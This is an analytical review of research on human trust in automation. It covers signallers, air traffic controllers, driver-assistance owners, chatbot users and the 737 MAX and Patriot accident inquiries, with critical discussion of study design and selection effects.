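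### Signallers who understand the automation

Railway signallers see their automation act all day. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied Automated Route Setting, a British system that sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which late train should go first. It does not show which route it will set next. Signallers watch it and step in when they expect a poor decision, usually by setting a route themselves before the system does.

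The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All were men with at least five years' experience of the system, and took part because they were on duty and willing. Three were observed twice, which made 24 sessions of 90 minutes each, all in the late afternoon. Every five seconds, an observer recorded what the signaller was doing, and signallers also rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system.

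| Activity | Average share of the session | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the screens | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |

Signallers differed widely in how often they intervened, even at the same workstation with almost identical traffic. Balfe and colleagues therefore compared each signaller with others at the same workstation and sorted them into groups that intervened rarely, moderately or often. The eight who intervened rarely reported more overall trust than the five who intervened often. They were also more likely to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. How long signallers watched the screens was not related to any of their answers.

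The groups did not differ in how they rated the system's competence. Balfe and colleagues infer that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical work, and that trust there may differ fundamentally from trust in the laboratory. The first inference goes further than their data. The signallers all agreed that the system performed well in normal conditions, and strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. An opinion that everybody shares cannot explain why some intervene more than others. In laboratory experiments, people use systems of different reliability, and their trust differs accordingly. These signallers all used the same system, so differences in understanding were more likely to show up. Competence would presumably have mattered a great deal if the system had started misrouting trains.

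The signallers' shared opinion is better evidence of calibration than anything the pilots reported. After watching the system for five years, the signallers distinguished the conditions in which it worked well from those in which it did not.

The link between understanding and intervention could have several explanations. Signallers who can predict the next route may have less need to step in. Those who often step in may learn less about the system because they don't see what it would have done. Or signallers who like the system may rate everything about it more highly. One result favours this last explanation. Signallers who rarely intervened were also more likely to agree that the system gives explicit information about what it will do, although it does not show which route it will set. Nobody tested what the signallers knew about the system.

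Balfe and colleagues compared groups on 19 statements for three activities, so about three of the 57 comparisons would reach significance by chance. Nine did, which suggests that some of the differences are real, but it is unclear which. A single session may not show how a signaller usually works. One man worked at the same workstation on two days without problems but intervened far more on one day than the other, and the researchers could not explain why.

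Balfe and colleagues count interventions as disuse, but a signaller who steps in to prevent a bad decision is relying on the system correctly, so frequent intervention does not prove that a signaller trusts it too little. The researchers did not compare the resulting delays, so the signallers who let the system run may have been either better calibrated or more complacent.

### Advice that matches a controller's own style

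The F-16 pilots liked a manoeuvre they already knew, but nobody had offered them a different one. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) tested the effect of a familiar style of decision directly in a simulator study of 16 experienced air traffic controllers. The controllers first resolved the same conflict between two aircraft four times, without knowing it was repeated. Westin then showed each controller either their own solution or a colleague's different one, presented as advice from an automated aid. Both solutions were safe.

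Controllers more often accepted advice based on their own solutions, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. Because the same controllers received both kinds of advice, differences in personality or general trust in automation cannot explain the result. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that familiarity raises acceptance than the pilots' explanations or the signallers' questionnaires are.

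Yet the controllers disagreed with their own solutions in 25% of cases. Westin's later analysis suggests this was partly because controllers were consistent in their general approach, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but not in details such as the exact heading. An aid that copied a controller's old solution exactly could therefore differ from what that controller would choose later. Controllers also disagreed with one another, so an aid with a single style would not suit them all.

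In a follow-up with five experienced controllers, Westin varied whether the advice supposedly came from a human or a machine. The controllers slightly preferred the human adviser in a questionnaire. Their behaviour in the simulator showed no such preference, though five people are too few to rule one out. In another follow-up, nine trainees accepted advice that matched their own style only slightly more often than other advice. The trainees solved conflicts differently when they had a more informative display, so advice based on their solutions with the older display may no longer have matched their style.

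Westin suggests that matching a user's style may help most when an organization introduces a new aid, but warns that matching can raise trust and acceptance regardless of how well the aid performs. Matching can also make an aid less useful. If the plant operator's aid copied her way of diagnosing faults so closely that it always gave her answer, she would accept its advice every time but still get 75 diagnoses in 100 right, as she would alone. The original aid could raise that to 90 or more because it sometimes disagreed with her.

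## Long-term use and population surveys

Most people who buy a car with driver assistance or try a chatbot get no training, and unlike a signaller at work, they can stop using the system whenever they like. Some researchers follow such users for weeks or months to see how their trust develops. Others survey many people once, which is cheaper but usually misses those who have already stopped using the system.

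### How quickly drivers settle

The most detailed record of trust growing on the road comes from the 15 drivers, mentioned earlier, who drove one route ten times with adaptive cruise control. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found that learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning, rising quickly at first and then more and more slowly. All three had levelled off by the time each driver had covered 185 km, in about three and a half hours, and did not decline afterwards.

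Under a power law, the gap between a driver's current and final level of trust after n drives is proportional to n^(−k), where a larger k means the gap closes faster. If k were 1, the second drive would close half of the gap that remained after the first, and the last five drives together would close only a tenth of that same gap. Such a curve never becomes completely flat, so trust levelled off only in the sense that further changes were too small to detect among 15 people.

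The plain Beta model gives almost the same shape. If a driver starts with a weak estimate of 0.90 and sees only successes, the estimate is 0.067 short of certainty after one success, 0.029 short after five and 0.017 short after ten. Lee and Moray's equation instead produces an exponential curve, closing 43% of the remaining gap on every trial. But the average of many exponential curves with different speeds looks much like a power law, so a good fit to the group's average is weak evidence of how any one driver learns.

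The length of the curve is more useful because, at this pace, trust would still have been changing when many simulator experiments ended, including the 17-minute drive in which six people hit an obstacle.

Drivers' trust can also settle before they have experienced the system's important failures. Suppose that cruise control fails in a certain way once every 2,000 km. Only about 9% of drivers will meet that failure in their first 185 km, so the rest will settle on a level of trust without taking it into account. An owner who uses the system for 7,500 km a year has a 98% chance of meeting it within the year. For a failure that happens once every 100,000 km, the chance is 7%. Owners can therefore learn common limits through a year or so of ordinary use, but most will never meet the rare ones, and those who do will probably be at their most trusting when it happens. Reading about rare limits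 in the manual is little help if owners, like Beggiato's drivers, forget the ones they never meet.

### Six months with a new car

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022) reports on 39 drivers who had bought a car with adaptive cruise control within the six weeks before the study and had never owned one before. They took a test of their mental model of the system at the start, after two, four, eight and 16 weeks, and after six months. Every week they also reported how far they had driven with the system and whether anything it did had confused them.

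The owners' understanding improved over the six months, mostly because they learned more about the system's limits. This seems to contradict the earlier road study, in which knowledge of limits faded, but the owners drove wherever they liked, so they probably met more of the limits than people who repeated one route. The drivers in that study also had more to forget, because Beggiato and colleagues had made sure they knew the manual from the start.

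The test itself may also have taught the owners something. Being asked whether the system can detect a stationary car gives a driver a reason to watch for one, and six rounds of such questions are somewhat like the periodic reminders that Beggiato and colleagues want. A comparison group that took only the first and last tests would show how much of the improvement came from driving.

The average also combines drivers whose results differed with how much they knew about the system. Those who knew a lot improved, whether or not they were confident of their knowledge, while those who knew little did not, and some of them did worse on the last test than on the first. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety was most concerned about drivers who knew little but were highly confident, since they have no obvious reason to look anything up. If the researchers grouped drivers by their first score, the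 widening gap is probably real, because luck on a first test tends to even out later, which would narrow the gap. If they grouped drivers by their scores over the whole study, some of the gap comes from the grouping.

At the end, the owners drove in a simulator that included some events cruise control could not handle. Their test scores did not predict how well they responded, which the foundation attributes to the small number of drivers it could test during the pandemic. As a group, the owners did better in both knowledge and driving than people in an earlier study who had only nominal training, and worse than those who had thorough training.

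So a good course taught drivers more about the system's limits than half a year of driving did. The comparison slightly favors the course, though, if the trained group took its test soon afterward, because six months later those drivers might have forgotten the limits they had not encountered.

### What owners know about their systems

Surveys of owners suggest that many people use driver assistance for years without learning its limits. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews several. In one from 2009, only 42% of owners of adaptive cruise control knew all three limits they were asked about. In another, about 30% of 130 Volvo owners did not know that the system had difficulty in curves and roundabouts. A 2021 survey found that 47% of owners held some false belief about cruise control, such as that it copes well with stationary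 vehicles. Each survey asked different questions, so these percentages do not form a trend.

Huang and colleagues tested 287 users in China on 49 statements about newer driver-assistance systems, some of which can change lanes and overtake. Only 27 users (9%) had a fairly strong mental model of even the two older functions, cruise control and lane centring.

People who were more familiar with driver assistance tended to differ from others in how well they understood it. But Huang and colleagues measured familiarity by asking people to rate, from 1 to 10, how experienced they were, how far they considered themselves early adopters and how easily they learned to use such systems. Only the first rating is about exposure. Someone who enjoys new technology could score highly on the other two after a week of ownership, and might also have learned about the system by reading the manual.

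Respondents also reported whether they had ever had an accident while using the system, but their answers can help explain trust only among current users. Owners who stopped using the system after a collision would be unlikely to respond, so such surveys probably understate how much a bad failure reduces trust.

### Growing less willing to delegate

In a ten-month study of more than 1,000 people in the United States, participants became less willing over six surveys to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it, especially for personally meaningful activities, according to a summary by the podcast network WRKdefined. This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity with chatbots raised trust. Participants' willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. The summary does not give the size of the decline.

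*A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* has the same design, so the two are very probably the same study. Its researchers, at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed Americans every two months from September 2024 to July 2025.

About half of the participants had dropped out by the last survey. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports 1,007 people in the first survey and 514 in the last, even though pay rose slightly with each survey and participants who completed all six received a $10 bonus. *From Creepiness to Delegation* (Ehrhardt) gives 434 for the last survey, perhaps because that figure excludes people who missed a survey and came back. From the fourth survey onwards, the researchers re-invited all the original participants (IWM, *Data for the HMC (Human Machine Communication) project*).

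Over the same period, the share of participants who used AI rose from 76% to 89%. Dropout from the study could explain this rise. The number of users in the study fell from about 766 to 459, and the number of non-users from about 241 to 55. If 60% of users and 23% of non-users had stayed in the study, the share would have risen just as much without anyone starting or stopping using AI. The researchers noticed that many non-users remained non-users.

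The screening also removed some disappointed users. Participants in the second survey, IWM's *AI Trends_Wave2*, first had to answer "Are you currently using language-based AI systems?" and then whether they planned to use them, or were open to doing so, in the next couple of months. Anyone who answered no to both had to leave without pay. The data would therefore exclude a person who had tried a chatbot, hated it and given it up for good.

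These losses make the reported fall in willingness to delegate more believable. The people who remained were more likely to use AI than those who left, which should have raised the average. It seems to have fallen anyway, so it is more likely that people changed their minds.

### Better calibration or disappointment

WRKdefined's summary describes the fall as calibration. Checking that would require knowing how well the chatbots did the tasks. Suppose a chatbot writes an acceptable personal letter seven times out of ten. A user who expected nine good letters out of ten and now expects seven has become calibrated. A user who went from expecting nine to expecting four has overreacted, and one who went from seven to five has replaced a correct belief with a wrong one. All three would probably report being less willing to delegate.

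A fourth user may still expect seven good letters from the chatbot but have decided that she should write letters to friends herself. Her trust in the chatbot may be unchanged even though she now wants something different from a letter.

Participants delegated fewer personal tasks but kept delegating professional writing, whereas general disillusionment with AI should have reduced both. This pattern fits calibration if chatbots are worse at personal tasks, which is plausible because a chatbot knows little about a user's friends unless she describes them. But participants also became less willing to disclose information. A user who tells the chatbot less will get blander letters, which gives her another reason to stop asking for them. Her low opinion of its letters would then be accurate, but partly because she had withheld information.

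This evidence does not clearly show whether the fall reflects calibration or disappointment. Leading chatbots became more capable during those ten months, so a user whose expectations were accurate at the start should have become more willing to delegate most tasks. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask participants to predict how many of ten sample letters a chatbot would write well, then have other people judge the letters without knowing who wrote them.

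The survey questions make it hard to link trust to any one system. In the second survey, participants chose their favourite AI and rated it on five scales, such as inaccurate to accurate and untrustworthy to trustworthy. A user who had switched chatbots because she distrusted the first would have rated the new one, so her trust would look steady.

Asking people the same question repeatedly may also change their answers. The same questionnaire includes a question about whether people have "a feeling that there is something shady" when they use their favourite AI. Someone who had never considered this might start to after being asked three or four times.

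Ehrhardt plans to avoid some of these problems by comparing each person with their own average, testing whether someone who finds their AI creepier than usual trusts it less two months later. Lasting differences between people, such as a general enthusiasm for technology, cannot produce such a link, but news of a data leak could, because it would affect both creepiness and trust.

### Four weeks with Snapchat's chatbot

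Questionnaires with fixed scales show that trust changed, but rarely why. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked open questions instead. They used their own networks to recruit 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 18 to 30 who had hardly used My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. Participants used it as they liked for four weeks in 2024, and 25 of them completed all three surveys.

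Most participants found My AI helpful for everyday suggestions. One reported, "I could make a banger carbonara from what it told me." Many would not rely on it for scientific or factual questions because it gave no sources they could check. Lee and See call this kind of distinction specificity, though nobody tested whether My AI was better at recipes than at science.

Participants' expectations affected how they judged My AI. Those who treated it as a search tool compared it with other AI systems and were often disappointed, while those who treated it as a social chatbot tolerated more imprecision. This resembles Beggiato's experiment with different descriptions of the same cruise control. But the My AI participants chose how to see the system, and those who used it for searching may also have asked harder questions and received worse answers.

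Nearly all participants were unsure what data My AI collected, and many limited what they told it. Some also distrusted it because Snapchat makes money from advertising. These concerns are separate from accuracy, so a participant could believe that every answer was correct and still be unwilling to depend on the chatbot, and more practice or better accuracy would not change her mind.

After four weeks, some participants found it more natural to ask My AI questions and had found new uses for it. Others had become more critical as they noticed errors and advertisements, and several had decided to stop using it when the study ended. Outside the study, they might have stopped in the first week, and a later survey of users would have missed them. Landerberg and colleagues could record their reasons because the participants had agreed to keep using it. But they could not estimate how common each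 reaction is among users from a sample of 27 acquaintances and friends of acquaintances.

Programmers seem to divide in a similar way. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students reported whether their trust in the coding assistant Copilot had risen or fallen, right after using it and again after a longer project. Among those whose trust had risen at first, 48.6% reported a further rise after the project and 40.0% reported a fall. An average would have shown little change and hidden both groups. Students new to Copilot were more likely to report an initial rise than those who had used it before (60.0% against 38.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

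### What people report about errors and understanding

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports how users recalled their trust in chatbots changing after they encountered hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant loss.

Someone who already expects errors loses little trust when one occurs, so unchanged trust can be a sign of calibration. It can also mean that the person never took the error seriously. The survey also caused some of the loss of trust it measured, because a few participants first learned about hallucinations from an example in the questionnaire. One of them wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT altogether.

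People who know more about a system do not always trust it more. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed 115 people, mostly young adults and many of them computer science students. Those who thought they understood language models trusted ChatGPT less, while familiarity had no clear link with trust. The evidence for the effect of understanding is weak (p = 0.044). The analysis tested three possible influences, and three independent tests have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result even when none of the influences has any effect.

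In contrast, the British signallers who felt they understood their automation trusted it more. Both findings could be right. The signallers' system worked well in normal conditions, so a signaller who understood it had good reason to rely on it. A chatbot writes just as fluently when it is wrong, so a student who learns this has reason to trust it less than its fluency suggests. Understanding would then raise or lower trust depending on where it started. Both groups only rated their own understanding.

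### Larger surveys

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults, covering ten kinds of work. For each kind, the researchers asked whether people used AI, how much of the task it performed, whether it had saved time and how much they edited the results. One in five said AI now did at least one task that had previously gone to somebody else. Among people who did a given kind of work, between 25% and 57% used AI for it.

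These questions measure reliance, which can have causes other than trust. Workers may hand a task to AI because they trust it, or because their employer no longer pays for a contractor. The question about editing comes closest to measuring whether people check the AI's work, but someone can check every figure in a report without changing anything, or rewrite the introduction without looking at the figures.

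The survey is consistent with the earlier fall in willingness to delegate, because it covered work, where willingness had been fairly stable, and took place more than a year later with different people. Determining whether delegation had risen would require putting the same questions to comparable people in two surveys a year apart.

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed the answers of 30,994 people in 35 countries on whether they would let AI take over socially important roles. With nearly 900 people per country on average, they could detect fairly small differences between countries. But even a very large survey, if it takes place only once, cannot show whether experience with AI makes people willing to hand over such roles or whether willing people seek out the experience.

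### Why training can appear to raise trust

Surveys often ask people whether they have had training in AI and whether they trust it. Trained people may report more trust even if training has no effect, because people who already trust AI may be more likely to sign up. Suppose an employer offers 1,000 workers a voluntary course. Half of them already trust AI, and 60% of that half take the course, compared with 20% of the sceptics. If the course changes nobody's mind, 75% of the trained workers will still trust AI, compared with about 33% of the untrained workers.

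| Workers | Trust AI | Do not trust AI | Share who trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Did not take it | 200 | 400 | 33% |

In a survey the following week, trained workers would be more than twice as likely as the rest to trust AI, entirely because of who signed up. The course could even have lowered trust without anyone noticing. If it had made 50 of the 300 trusting participants sceptical, 63% of the trained workers would still trust AI, compared with 33% of the rest.

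Selection can also make training appear to reduce trust, for example when a manager sends only the most reluctant staff on a course. Or training and trust may have a common cause: a company that spends money on training may also buy better software, which its workers will trust because it works.

Familiarity can similarly appear to increase trust when people who distrust a system stop using it. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot. Half have a good first month and rate their trust at 80 out of 100, and the other half have a bad one and rate it at 40, so the average is 60. A year later, 90% of the first group and 30% of the second still use it, and nobody's rating has changed. The average among the remaining 600 users is 70. A survey comparing them with new users would find trust ten points higher among people with a year's experience, although no one's trust has increased.

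People who trust driverless taxis are more likely to take a first ride, and people frightened by that ride are less likely to take a second. Riders would therefore probably report more trust than non-riders even if riding had no effect on trust. A better survey would question residents before the taxis arrive in their city and again a year later, whether or not they had ridden in one, and compare them with people in a similar city that still had none.

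An employer can estimate how training affects trust by inviting a random half of the workers and comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited, whether or not they attended. Suppose that invitations raise attendance from 20% to 60% and average trust by two points. If invitations affect trust only by getting people to attend, the course raised trust by 2/0.4, or five points, among workers who attended because they were invited. The employer would also have to plant some errors in the AI's output to find out whether those workers had become better at catching errors or only more willing to accept whatever the AI produced.

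## Accidents in which operators were unprepared for the system

Many users never encounter a system's rare failures, and surveys are poor evidence of how they would react to one. Accident investigators study cases where such a failure happened. Official inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 describe three separate failures: the system made an error, its operators did not expect that kind of error, and they had not practised a response to it.

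### A function missing from the manual

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled with its nose high. To compensate, the company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators, explains that MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acts only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicates a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

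MCAS made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences between the models, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. Boeing reasoned that pilots would not normally encounter MCAS and that existing procedures covered any malfunction.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21° too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only the faulty one, so it pushed the nose down when there was no danger of a stall. The bad reading also set off a continuous stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. An alert that would have pointed to the sensor was missing because of a software error.

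Pilots could move the stabilizer back with an electric trim switch, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released it. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5°, out of 4.2° of nose-down travel. If a pilot started from neutral and reversed only 2° of each full movement, the stabilizer would reach its limit on the fifth activation, even though the pilot had responded every time.

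The captain kept control by trimming after each activation, then handed over to the first officer without explaining this. The first officer trimmed too little. The force needed on the control column rose to 103 pounds, above the certification limit of 75, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, hold the nose up with the column and then trim away the remaining force. Its test pilots had discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one. Its simulator tests had not included a false sensor reading or the full 2.5° movement. The captain pulled back in under two seconds at the first activation, so the assumption about speed was roughly right. Boeing's mistake was assuming that pilots would then trim fully every time, amid several other alarms.

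Boeing and the FAA trusted the pilots too much, relying on them to correct a fault under conditions that no one had tested. Nobody had told the pilots that MCAS existed, so they cannot have trusted it too much.

The checklist for a runaway stabilizer was a suitable response to the MCAS fault. It tells pilots to cut off the electric trim with two switches, and 737 pilots had memorized it on the older model. But the training for the MAX did not cover it again, and the fault was hard to recognize as a runaway. In a typical runaway the stabilizer keeps moving, whereas in this fault it stopped, responded to the pilot's trim switch and then started moving again. The pilots needed practice in recognizing that the checklist applied.

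### The crew that coped, and the crew that had instructions

The day before the crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta with the same fault. The captain cut off the electric trim after 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. He later switched it back on, saw the nose-down movement return, cut it off again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

That captain knew no more about MCAS than the crew that crashed. But an engineer had told him about the sensor replacement, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft was diving. KNKT believes that knowing about MCAS would have improved a crew's chances. On the earlier flight, for example, a crew that already suspected the automatic trim might have identified the problem in fewer than 12 activations.

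On 6 November 2018, Boeing issued a bulletin that linked false sensor readings to the runaway stabilizer checklist, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on specific instructions but did not require formal training. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302.

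According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, the crew of that flight used the electric trim against MCAS, then cut it off as the checklist required, but could not trim by hand. The crew had not reduced thrust, and the resulting speed made manual control extremely difficult, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. They then appear to have switched the electric trim back on, which allowed MCAS to push the nose down again.

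| Flight | What the airline had been told about MCAS | Did the crew cut off the electric trim? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043 | Nothing | Yes, after 12 activations | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Nothing | No | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Written instructions on the fault | Yes, but could not trim by hand | Crashed |

The two crashes killed 346 people. Before the second, the authorities had issued a bulletin about the fault but had not addressed pilots' lack of practice in handling it. Laboratory evidence suggests that written instructions may not be enough, since 43% of the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. The Ethiopian crew, however, did recognize the checklist they needed. They had difficulty carrying it out at high speed, which pilots cannot rehearse by reading a bulletin.

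The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates once in response to a false reading and never moves the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the column. The company also began preparing new computer-based training. Boeing had designed MCAS partly to make simulator training unnecessary, but when the FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, it required pilots to train in a simulator first, including on how to handle a runaway stabilizer.

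### One minute to identify a missile

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members.

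The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery mistook the Tornado for a missile. Patriot identified missiles by their flight profile and by their failure to answer an electronic query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Its computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a second IFF mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it.

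The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the surrounding air traffic.

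In a separate incident, the Patriot system classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot. The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the operators' training and the system's largely automatic operation were suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

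Those numbers affect how far a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose Patriot detects every missile and mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. In a drill with 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft, practically every alarm would be real. With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, about four of the 13 alarms would be false. A crew that kept the level of trust that was right for the drill would trust the same system too much in Iraq.

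A crew with calibrated trust in the system might still have fired. Suppose they knew that an alarm had a 69% chance of being real, that a missile would kill ten people at the battery and that a mistaken shot would kill two. If they had to choose at once, firing would lead to fewer deaths on average whenever the chance of a real missile exceeded one in six. They needed to know how long they could safely wait, and to have practised checking an alarm in that time.

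*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), attributes the Patriot crews' behaviour partly to the Army, whose guidance made automatic engagement the default and whose drills rewarded routine over judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the mistaken engagements happened in a mode where a person had to confirm the shot, but that requirement adds little protection if the person has learned to approve routinely.

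These incidents are often cited as examples of automation bias, including by Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. They report that operators had noticed errors on some displays and so had reason to doubt the system. But they also argue that following a wrong output counts as automation bias only if contradictory evidence was available, and that an unreasonable workload may rule it out. By that standard, the Tornado case is a doubtful example, because a general suspicion of the displays would not have told the crew that this track was an aircraft, and the IFF query had seemed to confirm that it was not friendly.

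The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the IFF system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. The British inquiry's published recommendations mostly concern IFF and airspace coordination. They include an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

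More human control also has risks, because operators trained to doubt a system may still misread it under stress. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the US Navy's similar Aegis system, whose training favoured human judgement and warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) could malfunction. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

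### Whether blaming training excuses the design

If investigators conclude that better-trained operators would have coped, a manufacturer can present a design fault as human error. Critics of such conclusions can cite MCAS. Boeing expected pilots to correct a false activation, so it classified this as a less serious hazard, which allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. An inquiry that blamed the pilots for not correcting the fault would repeat the assumption that had made the design seem acceptable.

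This dispute became public after the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The bureau gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Flightradar24 notes that the report's contributing factors concern the aircraft's design and certification and Boeing's training materials, and that the report does not address the crew's actions.

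The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) published its own comments because the Ethiopian report had left them out. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB proposed a probable cause that combined the MCAS commands with the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust. It also suggested that the airline had not prepared its crews for stabilizer problems. The NTSB called the report's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, since Boeing had informed every operator four months earlier. French investigators agreed that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

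Both sides criticized training, but the Ethiopian bureau blamed the material Boeing supplied, and the NTSB blamed how the airline prepared its crews. Accepting the NTSB's criticism does not excuse the design. KNKT defines a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made an accident less likely or less severe. For Lion Air 610, it lists the single sensor, the lack of guidance on MCAS and the crew's performance, and states that the list does not rank them.

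Good design can still prevent far more accidents than training. Suppose one sensor gives a dangerous false reading on one flight in a million, and unprepared crews crash in two out of three such cases. Training that cut this share to one in ten would prevent 85% of the crashes. If MCAS required two sensors to agree, and they failed independently, both would fail on only one flight in a trillion. Real sensors can share a cause of failure, such as ice or bad maintenance, so requiring agreement would prevent fewer crashes than this calculation suggests, but probably still more than training would.

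People have to use systems before designers have removed every fault, and some limits will always remain. Operators cannot count on learning those limits from experience. KNKT reports 25 stall warnings on 737s during or soon after take-off, mostly due to sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has about a 0.2% chance of encountering one.

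This reply is strongest where the limit was already known. The Pentagon knew from exercises that IFF often failed, and by March 2019 regulators knew what MCAS could do. The reply is weaker for Lion Air 610, because Boeing could not have taught pilots about a sequence of events it had not properly analysed. A better analysis would have given Boeing reason to change the design as well as the manual. The F-16's automatic collision avoidance system, by contrast, went through decades of development and flight tests before the Air Force introduced it across the fleet.

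### What happened to acceptance

Neither system lost the support of the organizations that used it. In December 2022, just before the Ethiopian report appeared, the US Export-Import Bank completed $281 million in loan guarantees to help Ethiopian Airlines buy several more MAX aircraft, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The purchase is weak evidence of whether pilots or passengers trusted the MAX, because the aircraft had been redesigned and the airline's reasons may have included price or delivery dates.

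The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because all nine engagements of ballistic missiles had succeeded or probably had. Kahn and colleagues write that Patriot was still a coveted weapon two decades later. The board accepted the system but recommended that operators rely less on its automatic decisions. This may have been a reasonable response to a weapon that was good at hitting missiles but poor at recognizing friendly aircraft.

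### Accidents chosen by their outcome

Accident reports can reconstruct events in more detail than surveys can. The Lion Air recorders captured the control forces, the timing of each trim input and the captain's failure to explain his trimming when he handed over control. That failure may have decided the outcome, but an experiment that counted only how many crews recovered would miss it.

But investigators study these events because they ended badly. Suppose they find that nine out of ten crews that crashed had no training in the fault. If nine out of ten crews overall also had no such training, the lack of training made no difference to the risk. To estimate the effect of training, researchers would need to know how many trained and untrained crews met the fault and how many of each recovered.

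Failures that crews recover from are often poorly recorded. The captain of Lion Air 043 omitted the stall warning and the use of the trim cut-off switches from the maintenance log, and the airline's duty manager thought the problem he reported was routine. Investigators examined that flight because the aircraft crashed the next day. If the next crew had also recovered and written an equally incomplete report, there might have been no official record that MCAS could fail in this way.

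The Patriot inquiries also do not report how often crews saw a friendly aircraft classified as a missile and held their fire. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules of engagement and that the accident had no single cause. Other crews with the same rules and training may have avoided this mistake because they had working communications or because the aircraft turned in time.

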